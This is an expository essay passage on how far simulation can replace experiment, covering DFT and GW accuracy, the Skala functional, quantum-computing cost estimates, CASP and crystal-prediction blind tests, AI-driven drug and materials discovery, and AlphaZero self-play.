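Moving from MP2 towards FCI improves accuracy and also gives chemists a way to check their results. If the answer barely changes from one method to the next, they have some reason to trust it. DFT offers no such check. *Utility-scale quantum computational chemistry* (Castaldo and Reiher, 2026) points out that the error of a particular DFT calculation is unknown, and that chemists infer its likely size from benchmarks on similar systems. They may have few relevant benchmarks for a molecule unlike any they have measured or computed accurately.

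### What extra computing buys for a band gap

The band gap of a semiconductor, the range of energies its electrons cannot have, determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell can absorb. It is much harder to compute than to measure. The simplest form of DFT, the local density approximation (LDA), treats the electrons around each point as part of a uniform gas, and the band gaps it gives are often only about half the measured values. The GW method calculates how the other electrons respond when one electron enters or leaves the crystal.

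The computational physicist who divided the nanotechnology scenario into five steps compares the two methods' computing times. He assumes that an LDA calculation with 100 electrons takes a minute on a 128-core machine, and that the methods differ only in their scaling exponents.

| Electrons | LDA, O(N³) | GW, O(N⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

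A computer a thousand times faster would reduce the last entry to 19 years, still too long to be useful for designing a device.

*Many-body perturbation theory vs. density functional theory* (Großmann, Thieme and colleagues, 2025) is the best comparison of the accuracy gained this way. It checks four versions of GW and two of the best DFT functionals against measured band gaps. The team had hoped to run GW on all 472 materials in an existing collection, but the three more demanding versions needed so much computation that the team limited them to crystals with at most six atoms in the repeating unit. That left 171 materials, and the most advanced version produced a usable result for only 101 of them. The remaining calculations ran out of memory or computing time.

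On the 94 materials that every method could handle, the two DFT functionals missed the measured band gap by an average of 0.58 and 0.82 electronvolts (eV). The simplest GW method missed by 0.46 eV and the most advanced by 0.30 eV. More computation didn't always improve accuracy. One GW method more elaborate than the simplest missed by 0.60 eV because it overestimates gaps by about 15%.

A band gap error of 0.3 eV is large for an engineer. It is about the difference between a green LED and an orange one. In a pure semiconductor at room temperature, the number of mobile electrons depends exponentially on half the gap, so the same error would change the predicted number more than three-hundredfold. An error of 1% in silicon's band gap would be about 0.01 eV.

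Methods that need less computation have since come close to this accuracy. *Band edges and d levels approaching GW accuracy at semilocal cost* (2026) describes a correction to fast DFT calculations that uses no measured gaps to set its coefficients. It is off by 0.36 eV on average over 402 solids. Carvalho, Marif and colleagues (2026), in *A data-driven approach for systematic correction of electronic bandgaps*, get similarly close to GW by applying machine learning to the output of ordinary DFT. Such corrections can still fail where the underlying calculation is badly wrong. For one copper compound with a measured gap of 1.04 eV, the first correction gave 0.02 eV, and it reached 0.78 eV only after a further term lowered the energies of the copper electrons.

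The 0.36 eV figure excludes 36 solids whose measured gaps are well below independently calculated values. Großmann and colleagues also say their best method is accurate enough to flag doubtful measurements. They may well be right, because a reported gap can come from an impure sample or a different crystal form. But excluding measurements that disagree with theory also makes theory look more accurate, so settling a disputed case requires making a clean sample and measuring it again.

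### From energy errors to wrong predictions

Chemists usually count an energy error below 1 kcal/mol, or about 0.04 eV, as "chemical accuracy". The standard is this strict because small energy errors can make large differences to reaction rates. Molecules must get over an energy barrier to react, and the rate k depends on the height of the barrier E roughly as

k ∝ e^(−E ÷ RT),

where R is the gas constant and T the absolute temperature. An error of δ in the barrier therefore multiplies or divides the predicted rate by e^(δ ÷ RT). At 25 °C, RT is 0.593 kcal/mol, so an error of 1 kcal/mol changes the rate by a factor of 5.4 and an error of 3 changes it by a factor of 158. If a reaction really takes an hour, a chemist whose barrier is off by 3 kcal/mol might expect it to take 23 seconds, or most of a week.

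The same two errors matter less at higher temperatures. At 500 °C they change the rate by factors of 1.9 and 7, so a given method predicts reaction rates more accurately in a furnace than in a living cell.

Errors can also change which product a calculation predicts. Suppose two reactions compete for the same ingredients, and the barrier for the wanted one is 1 kcal/mol lower. At room temperature, the wanted product outnumbers the other by about 5 to 1. A calculation that puts the wanted reaction's barrier 2 kcal/mol too high relative to the other predicts the reverse. However, a method's errors are often nearly the same for two similar reactions, so they mostly cancel when the chemist compares the barriers. This is part of why, as Castaldo and Reiher note, DFT often leads to sensible conclusions despite sizable errors.

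Rough methods are also good enough for screening. Suppose 100 of 10,000 candidate materials would work. A calculation that keeps 90% of the good ones and wrongly keeps 5% of the rest leaves 585 candidates to test in the laboratory, 90 of them good. This avoids 94% of the experiments but misses 10 materials that would work. A better method that keeps the same 90 good ones but wrongly keeps only 1% of the rest leaves 189 candidates. The added accuracy cuts the remaining work by two thirds, but somebody still has to make and test nearly 200 materials. Luise and colleagues say that screening with current DFT often passes too many candidates, and that a large fraction of them fail in the laboratory.

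### Learning from computed data

For decades, chemists could get more accuracy only by using more computation. Skala, a DFT functional from Microsoft Research, has weakened that tradeoff. Luise and colleagues trained a neural network to supply the unknown exchange-correlation term and left the rest of the DFT calculation unchanged. The network takes in the electron density and related quantities at each point of a grid, then passes information between distant points through the atoms. It has about 385,000 adjustable parameters, which is tiny by modern AI standards.

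The network first learned to give accurate energies from an older functional's densities. It then trained on densities from its own calculations, because in real use DFT adjusts the density repeatedly until density and energy agree.

The first version of Skala, in 2025, was trained on about 150,000 energy differences. Skala-1.1 was trained on about 400,000, and Microsoft Research's *Broadening access to Skala creates a faster path to predictive DFT* (2026) reported its results in August. On GMTKN55, the standard collection of 55 test sets for molecules of lighter elements, its weighted average error is 2.8 kcal/mol. The best competing functional in the comparison has an error of 3.2, and the long-popular B3LYP has an error of 6.4. Both are hybrids, which take about three to six times as much computation to evaluate as Skala. Skala-1.1 also has the lowest error on 32 of the 55 sets.

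Skala-1.1's accuracy depends on the task. It reaches chemical accuracy on the energy needed to separate small molecules into atoms, with an average error of 0.92 kcal/mol on 183 of 200 test molecules. The other 17 have electrons that no single arrangement describes well, and the training data included no such molecules. Including them raises the average error to 1.23 kcal/mol, which implies an average of about 4.6 on those 17. On a standard set of 76 reaction barriers, Skala-1.1's average error is 1.75 kcal/mol, enough to make a calculated room-temperature reaction rate wrong by a factor of 19. One of the older hybrids is more accurate on these barriers, with an average error of 1.22 kcal/mol.

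#### Where the answers came from

Skala was trained almost entirely on calculated energies, whereas AlphaFold 2 was trained on laboratory measurements. Luise and colleagues computed about 395,000 of these energies with methods at the level of CCSD(T), which earlier work had shown to be within about 1 kcal/mol of experiment, and added others from public collections. In their two main tests, they also compared Skala's predictions largely with computed energies, from methods at least as accurate, but they compared some of its predicted molecular shapes with shapes based on measurements.

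Once chemists had checked a method against measurements on small molecules, they could use it to compute hundreds of thousands of further data points without using any chemicals. An AI with enough computing power could produce millions more without a laboratory. Researchers can use such data to train new models, provided that the method that generated them is accurate for the molecules in question.

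That condition is hard to meet, as Skala's development shows. Luise and colleagues removed molecules that matched the test molecules from the training set, so the scores measure performance on new compounds. But when they trained versions of Skala without data on reactions, barriers or the weak attractions between molecules, accuracy on the broad benchmark fell on average to that of a much older class of functionals. A version trained on molecules at rest and along reaction paths was no better than those older functionals at predicting molecular shapes. To fix this, the team computed energies for about 20,000 slightly distorted molecules.

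Even with all the data, Skala-1.1 does poorly on some unfamiliar problems. Its error in comparing different cage-shaped arrangements of 60 carbon atoms is 8.2 kcal/mol, against 2.4 for B3LYP. It is about as good as established functionals for compounds of transition metals such as iron and copper, which matter in catalysts and many alloys. Its training data for these metals was minimal and covered only single atoms. Luise and colleagues expect more data to help. However, the methods that supply the training data are weakest for strongly correlated molecules, which have no single dominant arrangement of electrons, and Luise and colleagues say that producing accurate references for them will need new advances.

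#### Skipping the electrons

A learned interatomic potential predicts energy and forces directly from the positions of the atoms, without calculating electrons. This makes it faster than DFT, so it can follow thousands of moving atoms for far longer. It is a surrogate model in the strict sense, because it imitates another simulation. Castaldo and Reiher expect such potentials to replace DFT soon as the standard tool for large computing campaigns.

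Machine-learned potentials need enormous amounts of training data. Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25), which Meta and its partners released in May 2025, contains more than 100 million DFT calculations on systems of up to 350 atoms. The calculations used a functional whose error on the GMTKN55 benchmark is 3.2 kcal/mol, slightly higher than Skala's. A potential that reproduced OMol25 perfectly would also reproduce that functional's errors, and real potentials add errors of their own.

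Luise and colleagues propose using compute-intensive methods on small molecules to train a functional, then using that functional to produce data on larger molecules to train fast potentials. The plan is sensible and could make accurate simulation of large systems routine. However, an error at an early stage passes into every later model, and comparing those models with their training data won't reveal it.

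### Quantum computers and the hardest molecules

Quantum computers could in principle avoid the storage problem. They hold information in qubits, and each added qubit doubles the number of states the machine can represent at once. About 280 perfect qubits could represent the 10⁸⁴ numbers in the salt example. An algorithm called quantum phase estimation can then extract the energy, if the machine starts from a reasonable guess at the wavefunction.

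Perfect qubits don't exist, and correcting the errors of real ones takes many physical qubits for each reliable one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a given sum of money currently buys about 10¹³ times as many operations on conventional chips as on a quantum computer. A quantum method that scales as N³ will still overtake CCSD, which scales as N⁶, but only once

10¹³ × N³ < N⁶,

which means more than about 21,500 orbitals. With their rough figure of 17 orbitals per atom, that is a molecule of nearly 1,300 atoms.

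The threshold should fall as quantum hardware improves. Their forecast gives the first year in which a quantum computer could do some useful calculation more cheaply than a conventional one, and finish it within a month. That year is 2032 for FCI, 2036 for CCSD(T) and 2044 for CCSD. They expect no advantage over MP2 before 2050, and none over DFT at all, because DFT already scales as N³. If quantum methods scaled as N², the dates would be 2034 for CCSD(T), 2036 for CCSD and 2038 for MP2. The forecast extends IBM's development plans and past hardware trends by many years, so the order of the methods is more reliable than the dates.

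#### A benchmark falls to conventional computers

The FeMo cofactor is the usual example of a molecule that needs a quantum computer. It is a cluster of seven iron atoms, one molybdenum atom, nine sulphur atoms and a carbon atom inside nitrogenase, the enzyme bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. The cofactor's many unpaired electrons have a huge number of possible arrangements with nearly the same energy. One earlier attempt to simulate it with conventional computers left an estimated error of about 63 kcal/mol.

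In January 2026, Zhai, Li and colleagues reached an accuracy of about 1 kcal/mol on the standard FeMo-cofactor model, which has 113 electrons in 76 orbitals (*Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy*). Their key insight was that the cluster has many fairly simple states that compete, rather than one very complicated state, so the problem is to find the one with the lowest energy. They ranked 78,750 candidate arrangements with quick calculations and ran more demanding ones only on the best candidates. Two independent methods then agreed to within about 1 kcal/mol.

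This is good evidence for the view that greater intelligence can make up for limited computing power. Experts had treated the cofactor as a target for future machines, but people with a better understanding of its structure solved the benchmark with existing ones. Ansari and colleagues still wrote in December 2026 that conventional methods definitively break down beyond roughly 50 electrons in 50 orbitals, although the FeMo result is well past that size. Most of them work for a company that develops quantum methods for drug design.

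But the answer relies on extrapolation. The lowest energy that Zhai and colleagues computed directly with their main method was nearly 9 kcal/mol above their final estimate, and they closed that gap by extending the trend. Those calculations took 2.8 million core-hours, or about $114,000 at the cloud price used in *The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry* (Koh, Gratsea and colleagues, 2026). Reaching the same accuracy without extrapolation would take an estimated 4.1 billion core-hours, or $168 million at the same price. The extrapolation therefore cut the cost by a factor of nearly 1,500, but it introduced an uncertainty that has no formal theory behind it.

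The model also leaves out most of the enzyme. Zhai and colleagues went on to include more orbitals and the surrounding protein, using a less computationally demanding method. Its uncertainty of about 5 kcal/mol was too large to choose between several families of electron arrangements. An earlier experiment, in which researchers had labelled particular iron atoms with an isotope, ruled out one of these families. The calculations also identified a family that most earlier DFT studies had missed. The lowest energy of the resting cluster is only a starting point for working out how the enzyme makes ammonia.

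#### Faster is not always cheaper

In *Achieving Utility-Scale Applications through Full Stack Co-Design of Fault Tolerant Quantum Computers*, Gratsea and Otten (2025) cut the estimated quantum running time for a ruthenium catalyst from 22 years to one day by improving every layer from the algorithm to the hardware layout. A conventional calculation took seven days. In later work with Koh and colleagues, they found that the quantum computer would have to rent for less than $70 an hour to be cheaper than the conventional calculation for the same version of the catalyst.

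Koh and colleagues assume that quantum computing costs $7,000 an hour, the current price of a 36-qubit machine, although these calculations would need millions of qubits. Even at that generous price, conventional computing is cheaper for six of the seven systems they compare. The exception is the FeMo cofactor, for which the two methods would cost the same at a quantum computing price of $721 to $12,114 an hour, depending on how the conventional cost is extrapolated.

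Their other finding is more worrying for anyone who wants to rely on calculation alone. For a model of cytochrome P450, an enzyme that breaks down drugs in the liver, they found an energy about 20 kcal/mol lower than the published reference. Since both calculations were meant to find the lowest energy, the reference had to be wrong by at least that much. When they repeated the calculation with the older method, it could settle on the wrong state and still pass the usual tests for a finished result. They found the error without any experiment, but only because they ran an independent method.

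Castaldo and Reiher doubt that single calculations matter much, however impressive. They argue that hardly any chemical problem depends on one very accurate energy, since solving one usually takes many calculations and experiments together. They think quantum computers will be most useful if they can run routinely, partly to produce training data for learned potentials. Such data could strengthen the top of the cascade, which lacks good references for strongly correlated molecules.

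### Outside the benchmarks

Nearly all of these scores are for isolated molecules or perfect crystals with their atoms held still. Most real chemistry happens in liquids, with moving atoms and impurities, and a product is useful only if someone can make it.

Water is especially hard to model. In a protein, single water molecules can sit in buried pockets and hold a drug in place or keep it out, and Ansari and colleagues call predicting their positions "a formidable hurdle". To get a solvent's effect right, a simulation must also follow a great many molecules as they move. Each step covers about a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second), so simulating one millisecond takes a trillion steps, or 32 years of computing at a thousand steps per second. By 2010, a purpose-built machine had simulated a small protein for a millisecond, but it used simple hand-made formulas for the forces.

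Temperature can change which form of a substance is stable. Ordinary tin is a shiny metal, but below 13 °C its stable form is a crumbly grey solid. The two forms differ in energy by only about half a kilocalorie per mole, so a method with chemical accuracy could still predict the wrong stable form. Predicting the transition temperature also requires accounting for the atoms' vibrations, which a calculation with motionless atoms leaves out.

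Even trace impurities can have large effects. Replacing one silicon atom in a million with phosphorus raises the number of mobile electrons at room temperature several millionfold. Engineers use this effect to design chips, but they still have to measure how much phosphorus a particular wafer contains.

Finally, chemists can't tell from a low computed energy how to make a substance or which crystal form will appear. When the HIV drug ritonavir went on sale in 1996, its makers knew of only one crystal form. Two years later, a second form appeared in production. It was much less soluble, so the capsules no longer dissolved properly, and the company had to withdraw them and reformulate the drug.

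## Blind tests and laboratory follow-up in chemistry and biology

The scores for Skala and GW come from comparing calculations with publicly available answers. Blind tests provide stronger evidence because the answers stay hidden until the predictions are submitted. Structural biologists have held them since 1994 and crystallographers since 1999, so both fields have long public records of what computers could predict without access to the answers. In drug discovery and materials science, laboratories have also made molecules and materials that computers proposed and counted how many worked.

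### Why hidden answers matter

A public benchmark becomes less informative as people use it. A learned model may have been trained on the answers, or on molecules very similar to those in the test. Even careful researchers try several versions of a method and publish the one that scores best. Suppose a team tries 20 equally good versions, and luck shifts each score with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best score will be about 5.6 points too high on average. A blind test removes this bias because the team has to choose a version before anyone knows the scores.

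Blind tests have weaknesses too. Organisers can use only targets that someone has measured, so proteins that are very hard to measure rarely appear. Summaries can also overstate a field's accuracy by counting only the best prediction for each target, even though nobody knew beforehand which team to trust.

### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. Every two years, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) tests how well computers can work out that shape from the sequence of amino acids. Laboratories that are about to solve a structure hand over the sequence, modellers submit their predictions, and independent assessors compare these with the measured structure. For single proteins the usual score is

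GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) ÷ 4,

where P₁ is the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1 ångström (Å) of their measured positions once the assessors have laid one structure over the other, P₂ the percentage within 2 Å, and so on. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, a bit less than the length of a chemical bond.

AlphaFold 2, from Google DeepMind, transformed the contest in 2020, when the median of the best scores passed 90 out of 100. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2026) review the sixteenth round, held in 2024, in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*. In that round, 110 groups submitted over 128,000 predictions for 101 targets. They found almost no improvement on single proteins since 2022, and think the best predictions for most single proteins agree with experiment as closely as measurement error allows. For three targets,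 an assessor used the predictions to suggest corrections to the measured structures. Large proteins were the main exception. Of the 21 pieces whose best score fell below 90, 18 came from targets of at least 500 amino acids.

Groups did much worse on other tasks in the same round. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* found that over 30% of targets made of several chains were very hard, and each group got only about a quarter of those right. The other results in this table come from Kryshtafovych and colleagues.

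| Task in CASP16 | Result |
|---|---|
| Shape of a single protein | Close to the limit set by measurement error |
| Which parts of two proteins touch | Typical best score of about 0.8 out of 1 |
| Position of a small molecule in a protein | AlphaFold 3 typically off by just over 1 Å, close enough for a working chemist about half the time |
| Strength of a small molecule's binding | Rank correlation of 0.42 |
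| Shape of RNA with no measured relative | Poor for almost every target |
| Proteins and RNA with several shapes | Partial success on 5 of 10 targets, high accuracy on 1 |

A rank correlation of 0.42 means ranking about 71% of pairs of molecules in the right order, compared with 50% by guessing. The organisers then gave the teams the measured structures of the bound molecules, but their second predictions were no better. So even with a program that predicted structures perfectly, a drug designer would still have to measure how strongly the candidates bind.

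Kryshtafovych and colleagues think a shortage of data is the most likely reason for the failures on RNA. The Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures, released just 116 RNA-only entries in 2024. Antibodies are hard for a related reason. AlphaFold 2 relies heavily on comparing a protein with its relatives in other species. Where two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other, so the comparison shows which parts are close together. An antibody and its target have no shared evolutionary history of this kind. The best group on these targets combined an older, physics-based method with AlphaFold but still did badly on three of the eight.

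The Protein Structure Prediction Center's *CASP17* (2026) describes a "performance plateau" after the 2024 round and says that the organisers chose the 2026 targets from areas where deep learning has yet to succeed, including antibodies, RNA and moving structures. A team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories of the 2026 round, according to *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report from China's Xinhua news agency (Mao and Yang, 2026). The team's program runs several prediction engines side by side and picks the most promising result. The rankings only compare teams with each other, so first place is compatible with either a breakthrough on the hard targets or a continued plateau.

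### What AlphaFold replaced

Quanta Magazine's *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn't End It* (2024) calls AlphaFold the biggest AI breakthrough in science to date. Its public database holds over 200 million predicted structures, and *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) describes an even larger atlas from ESMFold2. Measuring a structure costs roughly $100,000, so measuring 200 million would cost about $20 trillion. That figure overstates the savings, because nobody would have measured them all, and many of the predictions are uncertain or nearly duplicate one another. But a biologist who needs the shape of an ordinary protein can now often look it up instead of spending months in the laboratory.

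AlphaFold 2 was trained on about 170,000 measured protein structures, which would cost about $17 billion to replace at $100,000 each. Anyone can download these structures, so an AI today could use them without that expense.

*Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, December 2026) gives some idea of how an AI would manage without that archive. It tested how well 12 coding agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could predict CASP16 structures within a fixed time and without a specialised neural network. The best agent, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 56.9 on the GDT_TS scale with access to databases of sequences and structures, and 24.1 without them. The lower score is not far above what two unrelated proteins tend to score. The agents came close to AlphaFold 3 where the databases held a similar structure, but got less than half its score where a search found none.

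This was not a blind test, since the CASP16 answers are now public and the agents may have seen some of them in training. If so, the score of 24.1 may overstate their ability. A stronger agent with more time might do better, but these agents also had trouble recognising a good answer. When they used standard energy formulas to choose between two of their own attempts, they did barely better than chance. Without a reliable way to check its work, an agent gains little from making more attempts.

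#### Motion and function

AlphaFold normally predicts a single shape, but many proteins switch between shapes as they work and some have no fixed shape. In one CASP16 task, teams had to predict the range of positions taken up by a flexible link, only six amino acids long, between two parts of a bacterial protein. None of the 35 entries came close to matching both kinds of measurement. *Modeling Alternative Conformational States in CASP16* reports reasonably accurate models of both shapes for five of the ten targets that have more than one shape. Kryshtafovych and colleagues add that all five had partial templates in the archive, so the programs may have been adapting known shapes.

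A correct shape can also leave out what matters most about a protein. In sickle-cell disease, one changed amino acid hardly alters the shape of a single haemoglobin molecule, but it makes the molecules stick together in long fibres that deform red blood cells. A protein's shape also doesn't show how much of it a cell makes, when the cell makes it, or how the rest of the cell will respond if a drug blocks it.

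### How cells respond to changed genes

Biologists can turn a gene up or down and measure how the activity of the other genes changes. Humans have about 20,000 genes, which makes some 200 million pairs of genes to try, so a program that predicted the outcomes would save many experiments. Several groups have trained large neural networks on data from millions of cells to make these predictions.

In 2025, Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders tested seven deep-learning models in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*. They used an earlier experiment in which researchers had turned up 100 genes one at a time, and 124 pairs of genes, in human leukaemia cells. The models trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the other 62 pairs. The competitor was a rule that adds up the separate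 effects on a logarithmic scale:

change from A and B together = change from A + change from B.

If one gene doubles a third gene's activity and another triples it, the rule predicts that the two together will increase it sixfold. The rule needs no training and no data on gene pairs. All seven models made larger errors than the rule.

Pairs that depart from the rule are the most interesting because their genes affect each other's action. No model was better at finding these pairs than a baseline that assumes nothing in the cell changes. For single genes missing from the training data, no model consistently beat a simple linear model, or even the average of the responses already measured. Csendes and colleagues reached a similar result the same year in *Benchmarking foundation cell models for post-perturbation RNA-seq prediction*, where the average of the training examples beat two well-known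 cell models.

Later in 2025, Miller and colleagues argued that the usual scores barely distinguish a good prediction from an average one, and that deep-learning models do beat uninformative baselines on better-calibrated scores. This is a serious objection to the claim that the models had learned nothing. But it doesn't show that the models can replace experiments, which would take much more than beating an average.

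Much of the trouble seems to come from the kind of training data. Ahlmann-Eltze and his co-authors found that training on a large collection of undisturbed cells helped only slightly more than starting from random numbers, while training on measured responses to gene changes did help. Observations of undisturbed cells, even many of them, may not be enough to predict how cells respond when a gene is changed.

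### Crystals

The Cambridge Crystallographic Data Centre runs blind tests of crystal structure prediction. Participants get a flat diagram of a molecule and have to work out how copies of it pack together in a solid. In the seventh test, each group had a year and could submit up to 1,500 candidate structures per target (Hunnisett, Nyman and colleagues, 2024, *The seventh blind test of crystal structure prediction*).

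| Target | Groups that tried | Groups that found the measured structure |
|---|---|---|
| Small farm chemical, two crystal forms | 17 | 10 and 9 |
| Organic semiconductor with silicon and iodine | 14 | 6 |
| Salt of a common antibiotic, two forms | 14 | 5 and 4 |
| Large, flexible drug candidate, two forms | 13 | 3 and 2 |
| Cannabinol crystallised with a second compound, two forms | 13 | 2 and 3 |
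| Simple molecule, with a blurred X-ray pattern as a clue | 19 | 1 |
| Copper compound | 8 | 5 |

The copper result is hardly blind, because another team published the structure during the test. Nearly every group missed the simple molecule's structure because its crystal repeats a group of three molecules in different positions, and most programs search only up to two to save computing time. Marcus Neumann's group found that structure, along with those of the semiconductor, the copper compound and both cannabinol crystals. Its work also helped show that the experimenters had misread the room-temperature structure of one form of the drug candidate.

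A list of 1,500 structures that includes the right one still has to be narrowed down. In the second phase, groups ranked prepared lists of structures by stability. Hunnisett, Francia and colleagues (2024), in the ranking part of *The seventh blind test of crystal structure prediction*, found that density functional theory generally agreed with experiment within its expected error of about 3 kilojoules per mole. However, rival crystal forms typically differ by only 1 or 2 kilojoules per mole.

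For the drug candidate, the calculations put both known structures more than 4 kilojoules above the best predicted one, which suggests there is a more stable form that nobody has found. A warning like this could have helped the makers of ritonavir. The prediction adds laboratory work in this case, because only an experiment can show whether the form will ever appear.

The standard calculations also ignore how crystals start and grow. With the antibiotic salt, the first experiment produced one form, and every later attempt, including exact repeats, produced the other. According to Hunnisett and colleagues, most of the 20 largest drug and farm-chemical companies now routinely use crystal prediction alongside laboratory screening.

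### Counting the experiments saved

Suppose 10 of 10,000 candidates would work. Testing them all takes 1,000 tests per success. Now suppose a simulator catches 80% of the good candidates and wrongly passes 1% of the rest. It passes 8 good ones and about 100 bad ones, leaving 108 to test, or about 13 tests per success. In general,

tests per success = 1 + f × (1 − b) ÷ (s × b),

where b is the share of candidates that work, s the share of good ones that the simulator catches, and f the share of bad ones that it wrongly passes.

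The number of tests per success can't fall below one, because somebody has to make the candidate and check that it works. How close it gets to one depends mostly on f, the share of bad candidates the simulator passes. A simulator that caught all ten good candidates but still passed 1% of the bad ones would leave 11 tests per success. Halving the original simulator's false passes instead would leave about 7. Rarity matters just as much. If only one candidate in 10,000 works, the original simulator leaves about 126 tests per success with the same accuracy.

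Someone who needs only one working candidate can stop testing after finding it. This takes about 900 tests on average without the simulator and about 12 with it, which could reduce years of laboratory work to weeks.

#### A search for drug molecules

CACHE runs blind drug-discovery challenges in which teams choose molecules they expect to bind to a given protein, and the organisers test them. The first challenge targeted part of LRRK2, a protein linked to Parkinson's disease, for which CACHE says nobody had reported a binding molecule. Twenty-three teams chose 1,955 molecules, and 73 passed a lenient first test of binding, or about one in 27. SGC, the research consortium behind CACHE, counts seven hits that other methods confirmed, or one for roughly every 280 molecules tested in the first round. *CACHE Challenge #1* (2024) describes the confirmed compounds as "rare and weakly potent", and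 reports that searches accelerated by machine learning did about as well as exhaustive ones.

Some teams did much better than average. *In silico screening of LRRK2 WDR domain inhibitors* describes a winning entry that started from 4.1 billion molecules. A fast program narrowed these down, more detailed simulations estimated the binding of 793, and chemists managed to make 59 of the 76 molecules selected. Five of the 59 were hits, about one in 12. Another entry, described in *Functionally active modulators targeting the LRRK2 WD40 repeat domain identified by FRASE-bot* (2025), had 8 confirmed hits out of 84 molecules.

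These ratios resemble the 13 in the example, but they don't show how many experiments the computers saved, because nobody knows how many of the 4.1 billion molecules would have bound. If one in 1,000 would, finding five by picking at random would have taken about 5,000 tests, and if one in 100 would, about 500. Testing a random sample alongside the predictions would provide an estimate of that share, though at these rates the sample would have to be large.

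The winning team then used two of its confirmed hits as a starting point. It searched about 25,000 molecules, ran detailed simulations on 672, and had 35 tested, of which 8 worked. The best bound nearly 35 times more tightly than before. The team needed about 4 tests per success, down from 12, at least partly because it now had real binders to start from.

### New materials, predicted and made

Google DeepMind's GNoME system produced the best-known list of predicted materials. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant et al., 2023) reported 2.2 million crystal structures that looked stable compared with previously known materials, and 381,000 that still looked stable when the new structures were also compared with one another. A compound is "stable" here if calculations indicate that it would not lower its energy by splitting into others.

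In each round of GNoME, neural networks proposed structures, density functional theory was used to check them, and the results went back into training. The share of proposals that passed the check rose from under 6% to over 80%. This saved many calculations, but the 80% measures agreement between the neural networks and density functional theory, which is itself a model, though a slower one. The laboratory evidence was 736 structures that other researchers had made independently.

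The materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri reviewed GNoME's predictions in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful at once. Many were close variants of known materials, and thousands contained scarce radioactive elements that no manufacturer would want. Their criticism is partly about usefulness, which GNoME did not try to predict, but it still matters for anyone who expects an AI to pick a breakthrough material from such a list.

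The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, tried to make predicted materials without manual work. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski et al., 2023) reported that the lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. It tried 355 recipes, and 37% of them gave the intended product.

*Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman et al., 2024) re-examined the A-Lab's products and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. The predictions gave every element its own fixed place in the crystal, but in real solids similar elements often share places at random. The paper argued that most of the supposedly new compounds were known materials with this kind of disorder. Ordered and disordered versions can produce nearly the same X-ray pattern, and the software that analyzed the patterns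 made mistakes a specialist would have caught.

The comparison patterns were also calculated from the predicted structures, because nobody had measured the targets before. Any disorder missing from a prediction would therefore also be missing from the pattern used to check it. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, acknowledged that a person could analyse the samples better and said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. The project did show that a robot can mix, heat and measure powders around the clock, but the critics have the stronger argument about whether the materials were new.

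### Laboratories directed by language models

Later automated laboratories have had clearer goals, which makes their results easier to check. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments for Ginkgo's robots to run. The goal was to lower the cost of making a protein with the contents of broken-up cells instead of living cells. GPT-5 chose the mixtures, analyzed the results and planned the next round.

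*A generalized platform for artificial intelligence-powered autonomous enzyme engineering* (Singh et al., 2025) describes work at the University of Illinois with a different sort of language model, trained on the sequences of natural proteins. The model suggested changes to phytase, an enzyme that farmers add to animal feed. Robots made and tested the variants, and a second model used the measurements to predict which ones to try next.

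| Laboratory | Experiments | Time | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Ginkgo | Over 36,000 reaction mixtures in six rounds | Two months to beat the previous best, after three rounds | Protein cost down 40%, from $698 to $422 a gram |
| University of Illinois | Fewer than 500 enzyme variants in four rounds | Four weeks | 26 times the activity at neutral acidity |

GPT-5 did little to reduce the number of experiments. Its advantage came from robots that could test thousands of mixtures at once, but people still had to handle the reagents and improve some of the procedures. The result also covers only one protein and one production system.

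The enzyme project comes closer to replacing experiments with prediction. An enzyme of 400 amino acids has 7,600 variants with a single change and nearly 29 million with two, so the team tested only a tiny fraction of these. But it knew exactly what to measure and could measure it cheaply within days. Each round also depended on results from the previous one, so a faster computer would barely have shortened the four weeks.

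## Skills trained in simulation and tested in the real world

Researchers have to make an enzyme before they can measure it, but a computer can play a whole game of chess against itself in seconds, and the result is as valid as that of any other game. Programs trained this way have surpassed human players without seeing any human games. Researchers who applied the method to games among people, and then to drones and fighter aircraft, have usually needed some real data as well, though sometimes surprisingly little.

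### Why self-play works in board games

In 2017 DeepMind gave its AlphaZero program the rules of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, but no human games. Its neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search follows the most promising moves several turns ahead and usually finds a better move than the network would alone. AlphaZero plays both sides of a game this way, then adjusts the network to bring its probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the actual result. The improved network then guides a better search, which produces better games to learn from.

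*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) reports that AlphaZero began with random moves and overtook Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, after four hours of training. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 games and lost none. Its full chess training took 44 million games. Two people playing one game an hour, day and night, would need about 5,000 years to play that many. The four-hour figure understates the effort involved, because DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games.

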